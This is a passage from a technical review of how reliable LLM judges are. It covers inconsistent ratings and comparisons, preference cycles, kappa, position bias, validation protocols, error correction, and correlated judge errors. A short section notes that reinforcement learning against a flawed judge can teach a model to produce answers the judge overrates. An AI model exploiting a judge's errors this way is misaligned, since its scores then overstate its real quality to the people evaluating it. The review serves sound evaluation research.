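This changes whenever ε changes. Wang, Song and colleagues use this construction to prove that averages can distinguish answers that single scores can't. But averages lose information too, because a judge that puts all its probability on 3 produces the same average as one that splits it evenly between 2 and 4.

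Judges make the problem worse by using only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had twelve judges rate the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts. Scores bunched near the top, even for rejected answers. On a 1-to-5 scale, Prometheus 2 gave both answers the same score about 60% of the time, and the larger Selene model did so about 44% of the time. A 1-to-10 scale reduced these figures to about 31% and 34%.

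A finer rating scale doesn't help if the judge leaves most of its values unused. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, its ratings tied 59.8% of the time and its comparisons 3.9%. At least 55.9% of the pairs therefore had equal ratings but a winner in the comparison, which is a conflict under TrustJudge's definition.

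When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it could usually identify the better one even if it had rated them equally. Its direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate on the 3,662 pairs where its ratings tied but the reference labels favoured one answer. Accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with small differences in the reference labels to 94.1% on pairs with large differences.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* argues the opposite, that comparisons can exaggerate tiny differences. On its 29 pairs of strong answers, the average gap between a judge's ratings was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale, yet both models picked winners in direct comparisons. But the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room on the scale for a difference to show. The study also had no independent labels to check the winners against. Landesberg's labels are stronger evidence that ratings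 hide real differences, although both effects could occur on different pairs.

### Using the whole distribution

For ratings, TrustJudge asks for a score on a finer scale, such as 100 points. It then adjusts the probabilities of the valid scores so that they add up to 1, takes the average and shrinks it to the original range:

S = [Σ s′_j P(s′_j | R)] × (s_max − s_min) / (s′_max − s′_min)

Here R is the answer, s′_j is a score on the finer scale, and the last fraction is the ratio of the two ranges. (As printed, the formula shrinks the scale without shifting it, so a perfect score comes out near 4 instead of 5. This doesn't change which answer scores higher.)

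For comparisons, it adds the probabilities from both answer orders and chooses the outcome with the largest total:

m[k] = p₁[k] + p₂[−k]

The outcome k is 1, −1 or 0, and the minus sign accounts for the swapped positions. Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.55 to X, 0.35 to Y and 0.10 to a tie when X comes first, and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 when Y comes first. The ordinary method records a tie because the verdicts differ. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives X 0.85, Y 0.95 and a tie 0.20, so Y wins.

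This method removes many ties, so fewer can be broken. Whether the new verdicts are right matters more, and exact agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. That measure favours a method that calls fewer ties, because it counts a tie as wrong when the correct verdict names a winner. Even so, the extra consistency didn't reduce accuracy.

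The remedy for ratings helps less, leaving conflicts on 15% to 29% of pairs. It also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which have to be meaningful. When Girrbach and colleagues used a similar weighted average to choose between answers, the larger Selene model's mean accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 78% to 82%, but Qwen3-14B's fell from 74% to 64%. Prometheus 2 scored zero because it didn't follow the instruction to output only a number. A small classifier trained on Prometheus 2's internal activations reached 73%, compared with 66% for its written ratings, so the activations contained useful information that the weighted average didn't capture.

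### How common cycles are

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents from SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle, and for fluency the share reached 67% with one judge.

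These results are compatible because eight summaries make 56 different triples. If each triple had an independent 0.8% chance of forming a cycle, the share of documents with at least one would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁶, or about 36%. The judge with that average rate, Llama-3.1-70B, had cycles in 33% of documents. The same calculation for Mistral-Small, at 4.1%, predicts 90%, but the actual figure was 50%, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. In the worst one, 30.4% of triples formed cycles, more than the 25% expected from coin tosses. (Triples that share a pair aren't really independent, so these predictions are rough.)

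Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the cycles, but this didn't consistently improve agreement with human rankings. A cycle is therefore more useful as a warning that a document is hard to judge than as a guide to which verdict is wrong.

Cycles also appear in judgments of long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

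### Measuring consistency without human labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE with 650 questions and six answers to each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. If y_ij is the verdict with answer i first, *intra-pair instability* (IPI) is the share of pairs for which the two orders disagree:

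IPI = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / (number of pairs)

This is a flip rate that also counts changes to or from a tie. The other measure, *weak total order violation* (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed:

TOV = min over rankings O of Σ 1[y_ij ≠ p_ij], summed over all i ≠ j

Here p_ij is the verdict that ranking O implies, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise.

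In the easy version of SAGE, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini-2.5-Flash. All thirteen general-purpose judges did worse on the hard version. The IPI of the best judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, rose from 0.072 to 0.250, and its TOV rose from 1.09 to 4.08.

TOV adds less information than it seems to. When a verdict on a pair flips with the order of the answers, no ranking can match both verdicts. Each such pair therefore requires at least one change, so TOV must be at least 15 times IPI. On the hard version, this minimum accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.54 of the 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. TOV therefore mostly measures order effects, and cycles and broken ties add little.

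Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. They had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Changing criteria seem to explain part of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

Human verdicts were also inconsistent, with an IPI of 0.145 on easy questions and 0.332 on hard ones. But the researchers gave the two orders to different people, so these figures partly measure disagreement between people and don't show how often one person would contradict themselves.

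### The case for tolerating some contradictions

*Pair Difficulty Matters*, from September 2026, argues that inconsistency measures give too much weight to answers of nearly equal quality. The argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer i a strength θ_i and gives the probability that i beats j as:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = θ_i − θ_j

The stronger answer should win 52.5% of the time when Δ is 0.1 and 95.3% of the time when Δ is 3. A reversed verdict is therefore almost as likely as the expected one in the first case, but strong evidence of an error in the second. The log-probabilities of the expected and reversed verdicts differ by exactly |Δ|, so a reversal on the second pair should count 30 times as much against the judge, but a flip rate gives both reversals equal weight.

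The study tested six small judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and on 200 student essays with human scores. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 9% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and 46% of the furthest quarter. GPT-5.4-nano did so on 72% and 90%. Yet their final rankings of the texts correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.676 and 0.691. Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.897 with consistency on the furthest pairs, but only 0.245 with consistency on the closest pairs. Twelve results are too few to rule out a moderate relationship for the closest pairs.

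None of the judges produced a cycle in which all three comparisons had a winner, but broken ties made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. The study argues that a broken tie can be reasonable. Suppose three essays have strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and a judge can only detect differences larger than 0.5. It should tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefer the first to the third. TrustJudge counts this as a contradiction, even though all three results match what the judge can detect.

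The human results on SAGE suggest that people also disagree most about close pairs. So a team that wants an overall ranking can tolerate many flips and broken ties if the judge is reliable when one answer is clearly better.

### Does the excuse cover conflicts between formats?

A judge agrees with itself only partly when the format changes. *Pair Difficulty Matters* limits its argument to comparisons, but Feng and colleagues also tested whether the answer with the higher average rating won the direct comparison. The two formats agreed on 46% to 78% of pairs for easy questions, depending on the judge, but on only 20% to 42% for hard ones. This drop fits the idea that close answers cause many of the conflicts.

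Close answers don't explain two features of these results so well. Even GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent judge, had conflicts on 22% of pairs in the easy version, where most answers should differ clearly. Some easy pairs may still be close, since two of the answers come from Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Also, if close answers led each format to choose a winner at random, the formats would agree about half the time, but all thirteen judges agreed less often than that on the hard version. Tied ratings are the most likely explanation, because a tie leaves no higher-rated answer for the comparison to match.

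Landesberg's results show that many such ties don't reflect real uncertainty, since GPT-5 usually found the better answer when it compared the two directly. Pair difficulty can justify a judge's uncertainty about close answers, but not its failure to record a difference it can detect. It also doesn't justify a reversal when one answer is clearly better, because at least one of the two formats must then be wrong.

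Agreement also depended on the subject. In the easy version, Gemini-2.5-Pro's ratings and comparisons agreed on 79% of factuality pairs but only 34% of safety pairs. An overall figure for a multi-task judge can hide a gap this large.

### Does training on several formats help?

A multi-task judge might agree with itself when the format changes, but these studies don't show that it does. Feng and colleagues' test of ratings against comparisons, TrustJudge, and Landesberg's study used only general-purpose models as judges.

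A judge that was perfectly accurate in both formats would never contradict itself, so training that improves accuracy in both should reduce conflicts. In Prometheus 2's training data, the comparisons matched the ratings, which should also help, but nothing in the training or merging directly rewarded agreement between the two formats.

The available evidence is indirect. On the hard version of SAGE, Prometheus 2 had an IPI 23% lower than its base model's, but so did Skywork-Critic, which can only compare answers. Training a model as a judge can therefore make its comparisons steadier even if the training doesn't cover several formats. Girrbach and colleagues' results give little sign that judge training helps with ratings. On the 1-to-5 scale, Selene Mini gave tied scores to about 59% of pairs, compared with 43% for an ordinary Llama 3 model of the same size.

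### Mixing ratings and comparisons in one report

Average ratings and win rates can favor different systems even when a judge's ratings and pairwise choices agree on every question. Suppose system A's answers to three questions get ratings of 5, 3 and 3, while system B's get 2, 4 and 4. A has the higher average, 3.67 against 3.33, but B has the higher rating on two of the three questions and should win those comparisons. Anyone who reports both figures should check whether the ratings and choices conflict on individual pairs or only in the totals.

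A team can have the judge both rate and directly compare the same sample of answer pairs, then count reversals separately from ties. Many ties suggest that the rating scale is too coarse, while reversals on clearly unequal answers need a human check. The report should say which format produced each result. It shouldn't use ratings to fill in missing comparisons, since the judge might prefer one of two equally rated answers when comparing them directly.

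Each format suits a different decision. A pass mark requires ratings. When the task was to choose the better of two answers in Landesberg's test, comparisons achieved 61.2% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, while ratings achieved 21.1%. The advantage was less dependable when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

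## Does a judge that works on one task need checking on the next?

A judge usually needs checking on each new task, because success on one task is a poor guide to success on another unless the two are similar. In one large comparison, Llama 3.3 70B matched human preferences 84.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 84.8% of the time, but when the task was to pick the objectively correct answer, Llama was right 66.4% of the time and Claude 95.6%. Checking is especially important for a multi-task judge, because a team can move it to a new task just by changing the prompt.

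### The same 21 judges on three benchmarks

Those figures come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. It used 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench (human preferences), 350 from JudgeBench (objective correctness) and 2,981 from RewardBench.

The table shows raw agreement with the labels for seven of the judges. Norman and colleagues ranked all 21 judges by Cohen's kappa, and those ranks are in brackets.

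| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (1) | 96.4% (2) | 95.6% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (2) | 95.6% (1) | 94.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% (3) | 79.1% (13) | 92.1% (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (5) | 66.4% (20) | 89.2% (17) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (8) | 66.7% (18) | 88.3% (18) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.3% (12) | 85.4% (6) | 94.4% (3) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% (17) | 86.8% (5) | 92.0% (10) |

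Llama's fall from 5th to 20th is the largest change in rank. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14 places, but the results table shows 15.) The kappa calculation isn't the cause, because Llama would still fall from 7th to 19th if the judges were ranked by raw agreement. MiniMax M2.7 moved almost as far in the other direction. A team choosing between the two by MT-Bench rank would have picked Llama, which was 20 points less accurate than MiniMax on questions of correctness.

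Exact ranks on MT-Bench mean little, though. Only 3.5 points separate 5th place from 17th, and all 21 kappas span 13.5 points, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench. Most of the judges already agree with the human labels about as often as humans agree with each other, so there is little room for a better judge to score higher.

A good result on JudgeBench is decent evidence that a judge will do well on RewardBench, and vice versa, but either result is much weaker evidence that it will match people's preferences. The published JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, while the MT-Bench ranking correlates with each of them at only about 0.50. JudgeBench and RewardBench have one definite right verdict for every pair of answers, whereas MT-Bench uses people's preferences and allows ties.

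Norman and colleagues used a single comparison prompt and switched off or restricted the reasoning of models that normally think before answering, so the order might change with reasoning on. They also didn't include any purpose-built judges, which can be just as uneven, as RM-R1-14B's results showed.

### Moving between subjects and formats

*SLMJury* found similar unevenness among small models that were given a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B, when it had to answer in a single word, was 95.9% accurate on mathematics but 58.7% accurate on general questions, such as choosing the sensible ending to a story. Phi-4 and the Qwen3 models scored only about 10 points lower on general questions than on mathematics. Since all these judges score well on mathematics, a mathematics test can't show which one will do badly on other questions.

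Changing the format had a similar effect. Phi-4 was the most accurate of the 16 judges at deciding whether an answer was correct, but it came 9th at rating MT-Bench conversations, where its scores correlated at only 0.21 with the reference scores. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first at 0.57. The reference scores covered just 80 questions and came from two much larger models, so the correlations show agreement with those models and not necessarily with people.

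Phi-4 still ranked first on summaries, where humans provided the reference scores. Across all 16 judges, accuracy on right-or-wrong verdicts correlated at 0.84 with performance on summaries. Some of that correlation probably reflects size, since the models ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a very small model is likely to be poor at both tasks. The correlation can help a team rule out weak candidates, but it's less useful for choosing among the strong ones.

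Even a new prompt for the same task can make an earlier check unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% with a prompt that asked for leniency. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% with a strict prompt when it reasoned before answering. But Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed within a tenth of a point across six such prompts when it gave one-word verdicts. A team can't tell whether a new prompt will change its judge's accuracy without running that prompt on labelled examples.

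### A case where judging did transfer

In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) found that evidence from other tasks can be more useful than a small amount of data from the task itself. They studied 195 practice conversations from one German university. In 57, medical students advised a patient about a tick bite; in 53, they talked to a parent hesitant about vaccination; and in 85, trainee teachers talked to parents about school. Experts had given each conversation an overall rating.

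Four small open-weight judges read the transcripts and scored specific skills, such as paraphrasing and showing empathy. A separate statistical model then learned to predict the expert's rating from these scores and some measurements of voice and facial expression. When the researchers trained this model on two sets of conversations and tested it on the third, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.533 with the expert ratings, compared with 0.420 when they trained it on conversations from the same set as the test conversations.

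Training on two sets kept its advantage over training on one when Hallmen and André used equal numbers of conversations, so having more data does not alone explain it. The judges' scores accounted for nearly all of the performance, reaching 0.523 without the other measurements. Asking one judge about skills from the experts' rating forms, instead of general qualities such as clarity, raised its correlation from about 0.32 to 0.42.

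However, the three tasks were closely related. All were practice counselling sessions in German, and the rating forms covered overlapping techniques even though they came from different theories. Also, the statistical model, rather than the judges, was trained on one task and worked on another. The judges were never given expert ratings.

The study measured only rank correlation, so a team that fails everyone who scores below 3 would still need to check its pass mark on the new task. Hallmen and André adjusted the scores for each training set because a 3 can mean something different in a medical consultation than in a conversation with a parent. The team would also need expert ratings from the new task to find out whether the ranking has transferred.

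### Why raw agreement and kappa differ so much

Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa for every judge, by 33.8 to 41.3 points. They call this *kappa deflation* and attribute it to chance agreement, but roughly half of the gap seems to have a different cause.

The raw figure leaves out every pair that the human graders marked as a tie. Kappa apparently includes those pairs, because the paper treats MT-Bench as having three labels (A, B and tie) with a chance rate of about one third. The two figures would then describe different sets of pairs. If they described the same set, the gap would be:

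p_o − κ = p_e(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a p_o of 0.849. If p_e is one third, the formula gives a gap of 7.5 points, but the reported gap is 33.8. The model's kappa of 0.511 implies agreement on about 67.4% of all pairs, including ties. On that estimate, including ties accounts for about 17.5 points of the gap, and the correction for chance accounts for the other 16.3.

Soumik's results on MT-Bench fit this explanation. The best judge in that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with an improved prompt, reached 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, a gap of 16 points.

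On RewardBench, kappa adds almost no information to the raw figure. The benchmark has no ties, and its labels split evenly between the two positions, so the chance rate is one half and the formula for the gap reduces to 1 − p_o, the share of verdicts that are wrong. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 6.0% of these pairs, and its reported gap is 6.2 points.

JudgeBench has no tied labels either, but its figures are harder to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the table lists 0.841. Claude Opus 4.6 has slightly lower raw agreement and a higher kappa. Gemini's raw figure may omit some pairs on which it called a tie or gave no usable verdict, and omitting about 5% of pairs would be enough to explain the gap.

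If a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench, it is probably good at picking the winner when people have a clear preference and poor at recognising when they don't. The kappa doesn't mean that the judge is mostly guessing. Guessing and failing to recognise ties have different remedies, so a report should give agreement both with and without the tied pairs.

Kappa also fails completely when every pair has the same correct label. RewardBench's standard loading program puts the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. The agreement expected by chance then equals the judge's accuracy, because both are the share of pairs on which it picks A, so every judge gets a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of no more than 0.05 on RewardBench for this reason. Once they randomised the order of the answers, the judges scored between 0.616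 and 0.898.

### Steady judges with a position bias

Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with both test-retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that repetition can't reveal a systematic bias, because the bias is the same every time and adds nothing to the variation that reliability measures.

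The table compares these two judges with three others. The first two columns of figures are from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
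| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Ties may have inflated the figures in the position bias column. The column gives the aggregate measure, |P(first wins) − 0.5|, which can't exceed half the flip rate when every verdict names a winner. For Qwen that limit would be about 0.095, but the reported bias is 0.192. If ties count in the total, a judge with no position preference that calls ties on 20% of pairs would pick the first answer 40% of the time and get a bias of 0.10. A team that allows ties should calculate position bias only from verdicts that name a winner.

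The effect of order is clearer in the flip rates, which measure how often a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and Llama's more than tripled, so a test for order effects doesn't transfer between tasks any better than a test of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini isn't one of the two judges that Norman and colleagues single out, because its overall position bias is below 0.10, but it changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs.

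Results on length bias also vary with the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (0.0009 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). They suggest that validation no longer needs to focus on length, at least for ordinary comparison prompts. Soumik used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the longer answer, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Soumik's test is more relevant to a team whose models tend to pad their answers.

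### Labelling a sample for each task

The most direct check is to have people label some of the outputs the judge will grade and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who tested 11 judges on 20 language tasks and recommended carefully validating a judge against human labels for the specific task before deploying it.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* advises web developers to start with 30 to 50 examples rated by people, and not to trust the judge until it consistently agrees with those people. For specialist subjects, *Build an expert judge*, from the same site, has experts mark each example as a pass or fail and write down why, which helps a team see where the judge went wrong. To save time, it suggests that a model can draft the labels and reasons for the experts to correct, but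 a busy expert may leave some of the model's mistakes in place.

A sample of 40 is enough to show that a judge misinterprets the rubric, but it provides little information about how well the judge catches bad answers. If 80% of the outputs are good, the sample contains only eight bad ones. If the judge catches four of them, its measured detection rate is 50%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 84%.

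The team can fix this by deliberately looking for bad outputs instead of labelling more at random. About 100 bad outputs narrow the margin of error to roughly ten percentage points either way. Choosing outputs this way doesn't distort the result as long as the team calculates the judge's accuracy separately for good and bad outputs, and the bad ones resemble those the judge will grade in practice.

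A team that uses one judge for six tasks needs six labelled samples, and perhaps more if some tasks cover several subjects, so it has to do about as much labelling as it would with six separate judges.

### Published checking protocols

Norman and colleagues propose a *Minimum Viable Validation Protocol* with five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or the related Krippendorff's alpha, next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
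2. Judge each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, without reusing stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, make sure position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps would catch many poor judges, and the fourth would have exposed Llama's weakness on questions of correctness. But GPT-4o-mini passes the fifth step, so the second should also require the flip rate. A team should also repeat the test at the temperature it will use. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1. Because the protocol relies on public benchmarks, it is a good way to choose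 a shortlist but can't replace labels from the team's own task.

Google published its own guidance in October 2026. According to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), it recommends giving the judge the same output several times to see how much the score varies, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using measures corrected for chance. Google warns that when most test items are good, a lenient judge can look accurate while missing the errors.

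The third part is to use several judges. Each can score a single criterion, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the score for factual accuracy. Two different models can also grade the same output to reveal disagreements, but they would still agree if both missed the same problem. The guidance mentions position bias as a known problem, but none of the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, includes swapping the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B would do extremely well on the first part.

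A team also has to keep checking after deployment, because the material changes and, as Norman and colleagues note, providers sometimes update hosted models without telling users. Netflix uses a judge to screen AI-written sentences explaining why a film might appeal to a viewer. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) reports that people at Netflix re-score about 300 of these sentences a week, and that the company retunes the judge if it has drifted from their standard. A person must approve any change to the rubric.

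While Netflix is tuning the judge, another model compares the judge's reasons for rejecting a sentence with those that human graders wrote. This can catch a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason and might fail on slightly different material. A weekly sample of 300 should reveal large changes but not small ones, because if the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, chance alone can shift the measured rate by about 3.4 points either way. Netflix hasn't published figures on how much the system helps viewers.

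### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Once a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall results. It needs two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. If t is the true share of good answers, the judge will pass:

observed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

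The first term counts good answers that pass, and the second counts bad answers that get through. Solving for t gives:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9. If its specificity is also 0.9, the true rate is 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%. The judge underestimates the rate because it wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly passes. If its specificity is only 0.5, the true rate is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, so the judge overestimates it.

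The correction depends on the accuracy of these two rates, which may not carry over to a new task. If the judge had a specificity of 0.9 on the old task and has 0.5 on the new one, a team that reuses the old specificity will report 87.5% when the true figure is 75%. The same error can occur when the task stays the same but the model being judged changes. A better model probably makes subtler mistakes, which the judge is more likely to miss.

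A judge with low specificity, meaning one that misses much of the invalid output, can hide differences between the systems it grades. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test of 14 models that had to decide whether pieces of feedback were valid. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would pass 87.6% of the feedback from a system whose feedback is 60% valid and 91.8% from one whose feedback is 80% valid, reducing a 20-point difference in quality to about four points.

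The correction can restore the difference, but it also magnifies any error. It divides by 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, so an error of one point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected one. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, and no correction is possible.

With enough labels, the method can work well even for such lenient judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a maximum error of 1.2% in the estimates from a regression model that accounts for each judge's two error rates and was fitted with five human-labelled datasets. The maximum error was twice as large for the best method that only combined the verdicts of all 14 models.

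### How many human labels a judge can save

If every task needs human labels, a judge saves less work than its price suggests. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) studied methods that use a few human labels to correct many judge verdicts. It proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

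The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Suppose a team wants to estimate how often a model is right. Human labels alone would give a certain precision with n examples. If the team can also get unlimited verdicts from the judge, it needs only about (1 − ρ²)n human labels for the same precision. To save more than half, ρ² must be greater than 0.5. For pass-or-fail verdicts:

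ρ² = t(1 − t)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [observed × (1 − observed)]

In the example above, the judge with both rates at 0.9 has a ρ² of 0.44, so the team needs 56 human labels instead of 100. The judge with a specificity of 0.5 has a ρ² of 0.19, so the team still needs 81. Both judges are slightly more accurate than the model they grade, but even the better one reduces the number of labels needed by less than half.

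To see where the limit comes from, suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. The most useful such judge never passes a wrong answer, so all its errors are rejections of correct ones. It then rejects 20% of the answers, and half of those are correct. If the model and judge both have accuracy p, the team needs 1/(2p) of the usual number of labels, which is again 56 out of 100 when p is 0.9. Since p can't be greater than 1, the team always needs at least half the usual number.

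Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings were smaller in practice than the limit allows. The problem is worst for the newest models, which may be more capable than any available judge. It is much less serious when the judge is clearly better at its task than the model. If both rates in the example were 0.95 and the true pass rate were still 87.5%, the team would need only 35 labels instead of 100. A sound reference answer can give even a small judge this advantage, although someone has to supply and check it.

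## What happens when one judge's errors reach every evaluation?

When a team uses one judge to train, select and test a model, the model's scores can rise much faster than its quality, and the team can't use that judge to detect the gap. Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The most useful checks don't rely on a language model's judgments.

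### One error at four steps

The same multi-task judge can filter training data, supply the reward in reinforcement learning, pick the best of several answers and score the final benchmark. FARE's developers, for example, used it both to pick answers and to supply the reward.

Suppose the judge overrates answers with headings and bullet points, as most of the judges in Soumik's tests did. When it filters examples, it keeps too many heavily formatted ones. When it provides the reward, it teaches the model to format even more, and when it picks among ten answers, it tends to pick the one with the most bullet points. The same judge then gives those answers high benchmark scores, and the team concludes that the training worked. If each step had used a different judge with unrelated errors, a later judge might have exposed what an earlier one overrated.

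Separate teams can have the same problem if they use the same judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that OpenAI's models were the most common judges. An error in one company's models could therefore affect many results that look like independent evidence.

### How selection turns error into apparent progress

Suppose a judge's score S for an answer is the answer's true quality Q plus an error E:

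S = Q + E

Quality and error vary independently from answer to answer. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 σ. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of ten scores is on average:

1.54 × √2 σ ≈ 2.18σ

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average the chosen answer's 2.18σ advantage over a typical answer is half real improvement (1.09σ) and half error in its favour. If the same judge also scores the benchmark, the measured gain is the full 2.18σ. If a second judge with independent errors scores it, the measured gain averages the true 1.09σ, because that judge doesn't tend to overrate the chosen answer.

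Choosing from more answers increases the overstatement. With 100 answers, the judge's scores show a gain of 3.55σ, but the true gain is 1.77σ. Quality still improves in this example because the judge's errors follow the same distribution for every answer. Reinforcement learning can be worse because the model may learn to produce answers that the judge overrates far more than usual.

Rescoring the chosen answers with the same judge reveals only its random errors, though these can be substantial. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tests models for specific applications, one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0.

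A different judge helps only to the extent that its errors are different. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the second judge reports on average:

1.09σ × (1 + ρ)

With ρ at 0.4, it reports 1.52σ, which is closer to the truth than 2.18σ but still about 40% too high.

### Different models, same mistakes

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

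Even unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, so tempting options don't fully explain the agreement. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A team that replaces an old judge with two of the best new ones may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

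Kim and colleagues then treated one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades two models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the judge are right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the model is right | 5 | 15 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 9 | 3 |
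| Both are wrong, with different answers | 6 | 2 |
| Only the judge is right | 25 | 5 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 78 |

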